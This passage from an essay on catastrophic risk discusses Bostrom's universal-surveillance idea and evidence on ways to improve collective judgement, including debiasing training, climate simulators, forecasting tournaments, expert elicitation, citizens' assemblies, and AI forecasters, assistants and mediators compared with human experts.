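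A general defence would instead need policing that could stop almost any attack while it was being prepared, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious recordings for officers to watch. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

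The argument for building such a system early is that countries can spend decades negotiating an agreement, while a blogger could publish a method of mass destruction in an afternoon. A government that waited for the danger to become clear would have no time to build it, so e₁ would be close to zero.

In the model, if late action achieves nothing, early action is worth any cost up to 80. If a worldwide surveillance system had a 5 per cent chance of producing a lasting tyranny as bad as the catastrophe itself, that possibility alone would add 50 to the system's cost. An added cost of 50 is too high under the original figures, but may not be under Bostrom's assumption about timing.

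The system would spare people from having to predict which invention will be the black ball, but they would still have to foresee how governments will use the power they gain, perhaps for generations. The historical record on that is discouraging. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, but he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and make people afraid to express unusual opinions, and that a bad world government might be impossible to replace.

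He does discuss building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. This would reduce the daily loss of privacy, but the next government could switch it on. More limited measures would be much less dangerous, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers do not need their own machines. But choosing such measures requires guessing which technologies are dangerous, and universal surveillance was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

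## Tests of ways to improve judgement

In the model of acting now or later, officials who misjudged both the growth and the size of a danger rejected almost any early action. Researchers have tried to correct such errors by training people, letting them practise on simulators, combining their forecasts, organising discussions and, more recently, giving them AI systems to consult. In the most convincing trials, researchers assign people to a remedy at random, test them on unfamiliar problems and test them again months later, but few trials do all three.

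### Training and simulators

Debiasing training teaches people to recognise and correct their own biases. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. The game, which gave players practice and feedback on their mistakes, reduced bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19 per cent both times.

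People might only have learned to recognise that kind of test question. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge checked this with business students, who also had to decide in class whether a racing team should compete despite signs of engine trouble. The exercise was based on the fatal launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the students did not know it was connected to the training. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the dangerous option. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new problem. Neither study covered scope insensitivity or growth bias, though for growth bias it is easier to state a doubling time than to train people.

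Simulators let people learn from consequences that would take decades to appear in reality. In the World Climate exercise, participants play delegates to the United Nations climate talks and negotiate cuts in emissions. A computer model called C-ROADS then calculates how much the planet would warm, and the delegates negotiate again if their pledges fall short.

In 2018 Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues reported surveys of more than 2,000 participants from 39 sessions in eight countries. After the exercise, people knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and were more willing to act. The gains were just as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets. Increased willingness to act was associated with a growing sense of urgency, but not with gains in knowledge.

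The study had no control group, and the second survey came right after the exercise, when enthusiasm was probably at its highest. Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez ran a more controlled test in 2012. People who had first tried to stabilise carbon dioxide in a simple simulator were less likely to show stock-flow failure in a later task than people who had not used the simulator. So practice can improve understanding of accumulation, at least for a short time.

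### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with questions about world events, such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to different experimental conditions, so its results are unusually strong evidence about what improves forecasts.

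They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In the simplest form of the score, an 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Some volunteers received less than an hour of training, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. In each of the four years, their scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained volunteers. Working in teams also helped. In the first year, teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone.

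The project then put the top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70 per cent kept that status from one year to the next, whereas most would have fallen back to average if they had only been lucky. Selecting the best forecasters therefore worked, but it improves a government's forecasts only if the government listens to them.

Most of the questions had answers within a year. The tournament also scored each question separately, so a forecaster could do very well without understanding how one event might cause another.

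### Shared and independent errors

The project improved accuracy further by combining forecasts. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones.

Suppose a group is estimating when AI will pass a certain test. Everybody uses the same out-of-date growth rate, which makes every answer 6 months too late. Each person also makes an independent error, typically of 10 months in either direction. The typical error of the average of n answers is

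√(6² + 10²/n) months.

| Number of forecasters | Typical error without the shared mistake | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 11.7 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 7.8 months |
| 25 | 2 months | 6.3 months |
| 100 | 1 month | 6.1 months |

Increasing the number of forecasters from 25 to 100 halves the error if their errors are independent, but barely changes it if they share a mistake. If they all assume the same inaccurate growth rate, for example, adding one person with a better estimate would help more than adding a thousand who make the same assumption. Something like this probably happened in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, where specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress.

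The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. This can help when forecasters have different information. Suppose two detectives each start out 50 per cent sure that a suspect is guilty, and each becomes 70 per cent sure after finding a different, independent clue. Their average is 70 per cent, but anyone who knew both clues should be about 84 per cent sure. If both had found the same clue, 70 per cent would be right and a more extreme forecast would be overconfident.

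### Structured questions for experts

Governments often need estimates of quantities that nobody has measured. In *structured expert elicitation*, an organiser asks each expert for a best guess and a range, then combines the answers by a fixed rule. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that also tests the experts on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the right answer.

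In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used this method. They set the weights with some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Weighted answers did better overall than a simple average in 26 of the studies. They did better because they were much more precise, although the simple average's ranges contained the truth somewhat more often. It is uncertain whether an expert who does well on test questions about the past will judge an unprecedented danger well.

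Elicitation can cover connections between risks. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates by 22 experts of how much melting ice could raise sea level. The researchers asked the experts how changes in Greenland and the two parts of Antarctica depended on one another, because adding three estimates as if they were independent could have made a very large rise look too unlikely. Researchers will have to wait decades to check the accuracy of most of the answers.

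### Citizens' assemblies

In a deliberative assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, discuss an issue with the help of moderators and give their conclusions. The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues tested this in 2019 by bringing more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats who took part mostly moved closer together, compared with a control group. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted, so the weekend seems to have had some lasting effect.

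Discussion can widen disagreements between groups. In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discussed issues such as a climate treaty with others from their own city. Most groups' views became more extreme. Mixed membership and good moderation seem to matter, although neither ensures that a group's conclusions are correct.

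Assemblies on AI have been less rigorous tests. In 2023, Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory on a forum in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends to advise on European AI policy. These events recorded what informed members of the public wanted, but did not test whether discussion helped people judge how a failure in one technology might spread to another.

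### AI systems against expert forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as expert human forecasters on short, clearly worded questions. The best evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where a team of its best human forecasters competes against a team of AI bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the human team won.

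| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance alone would usually produce a larger gap than the one in summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team in the table consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so adding the weaker bots hurt more than the larger team size helped. Bots may also make the same errors as each other. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, describes builders who add a particular model to a team because its errors differ from the others'.

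The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. An earlier projection, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), had put this at around late 2026.

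Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison with new AI systems relies on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

Another objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price and none reliably did better. Copying the price would have beaten most of them. But the superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, so this objection weakens claims of exceptional insight more than the claim that the two are equal.

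De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, now considers them close. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one such bot.)

### Forecasts about connected events

Judging connected risks involves conditional forecasts, such as how likely a water company's pumps are to stop if the power grid fails. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

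Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. For example, pumps may often stop during power cuts because storms damage both the pumps and the power supply, in which case a backup generator would achieve less than the forecast suggests. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what that change causes.

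Like people, AI systems have had difficulty forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous mathematics problems) that year, and that AI then solved one. If people and machines underestimate progress for the same reasons, averaging their forecasts will not help much.

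### People with AI assistants

A government might prefer to keep people in charge of forecasts and give them AI assistants. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with 991 people, some of whom could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the assistant made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that would not give forecasts.

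The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both versions helped people forecast better. People may have benefited from the information and the chance to think aloud, or they may have ignored some of the bad advice. The trial covered only six questions and did not test whether people forecast better later without the assistant.

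People with AI assistance can do worse than AI alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better, probably because people overruled the AI when it was right.

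AI can also help people reach agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age, and an AI system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest preference, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, a statement that a whole group accepts may still be wrong about a danger.

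### Judging research proposals

Many decisions about AI safety, such as which research to fund, have no outcome that anyone can score within a month. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgements. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test was 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one.

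The best model chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have been only slightly better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance.

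Nobody has carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong. The researchers' agreement with one another rose from 53 to 68 per cent after they discussed their answers and the less confident ones were left out. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. A second reader can quickly correct a misreading, which is a good reason for officials to discuss their scores before they vote.

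How often models agreed with researchers also depended on the kind of comparison. Baig and colleagues report that the best model agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. A ministry would therefore need to test an AI adviser on the kind of decision it planned to delegate.

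### More output to check

AI may save people effort on one task and give them more work on the next. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. But 41 per cent of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments.

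Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts that the burden of checking will grow as AI agents propose more ideas, and calls for new ways to keep peer review working.

This is weaker evidence of overload than it may seem, because a scientist can have a longer list of ideas and still test more of them than before, and choosing from a long list may produce better experiments. The participants came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The survey also relied on scientists' own reports of their backlogs and did not measure whether their decisions got worse.

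*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* argues more broadly that cognitive overload can reinforce itself. Officials who cannot keep up with AI may leave more decisions to the market. Companies that profit from attention then produce even more information for people to sort through, which makes oversight harder. The paper also cites research suggesting that human oversight of algorithms fails when the people in charge cannot audit them. It offers no new data, and some of its examples, such as lobbying and profiting from attention, are problems of incentives rather than cognitive limits.

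It also suggests that AI could reduce the load by filtering and summarising information. The British government tried this in 2025 with a tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures by theme. Officials who checked the results identified much the same themes. The tool would save less work if it also made it easier for campaigners to flood consultations with AI-written responses.

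### Where each remedy fits

| Remedy | Step it mainly helps | Tested on connected risks? | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing training | Understanding | No, on separate judgements | IARPA paid for the training game |
| Climate simulators | Understanding and agreeing | Partly, on links between policy, emissions and warming | American negotiators have used C-ROADS |
| Forecasting tournaments | Noticing and understanding | Mostly on single questions | British and American forecasting platforms |
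| Structured elicitation | Understanding | Sometimes, but few answers can be scored | European food safety, volcanic hazards |
| Citizens' assemblies | Agreeing | Not in the trials above | Ireland, Belgium and others |
| AI forecasts and assistants | Noticing and understanding | Weaker on conditional questions | Little public evidence |
| AI mediation | Agreeing | No, on separate policy questions | Little public evidence |
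| AI summaries | Noticing | No | Consult in Britain |

None of these remedies directly supplies the money, staff or legal powers needed for the last step, which is to act. But governments can decide in advance how they will respond to the results. In 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended that the country relax its ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution.

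Forecasting platforms usually have a weaker link to decisions. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Britain opened a platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020, and officials from many departments have made forecasts there. A good score shows that a forecaster was accurate, but ministers may never have seen the forecasts.

On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists have used Cooke's method since the 1990s to estimate the danger from an active volcano, and officials have drawn on their estimates when deciding which areas to close. The scientists can watch the volcano and update their estimates, and the officials already have the authority to keep people out.
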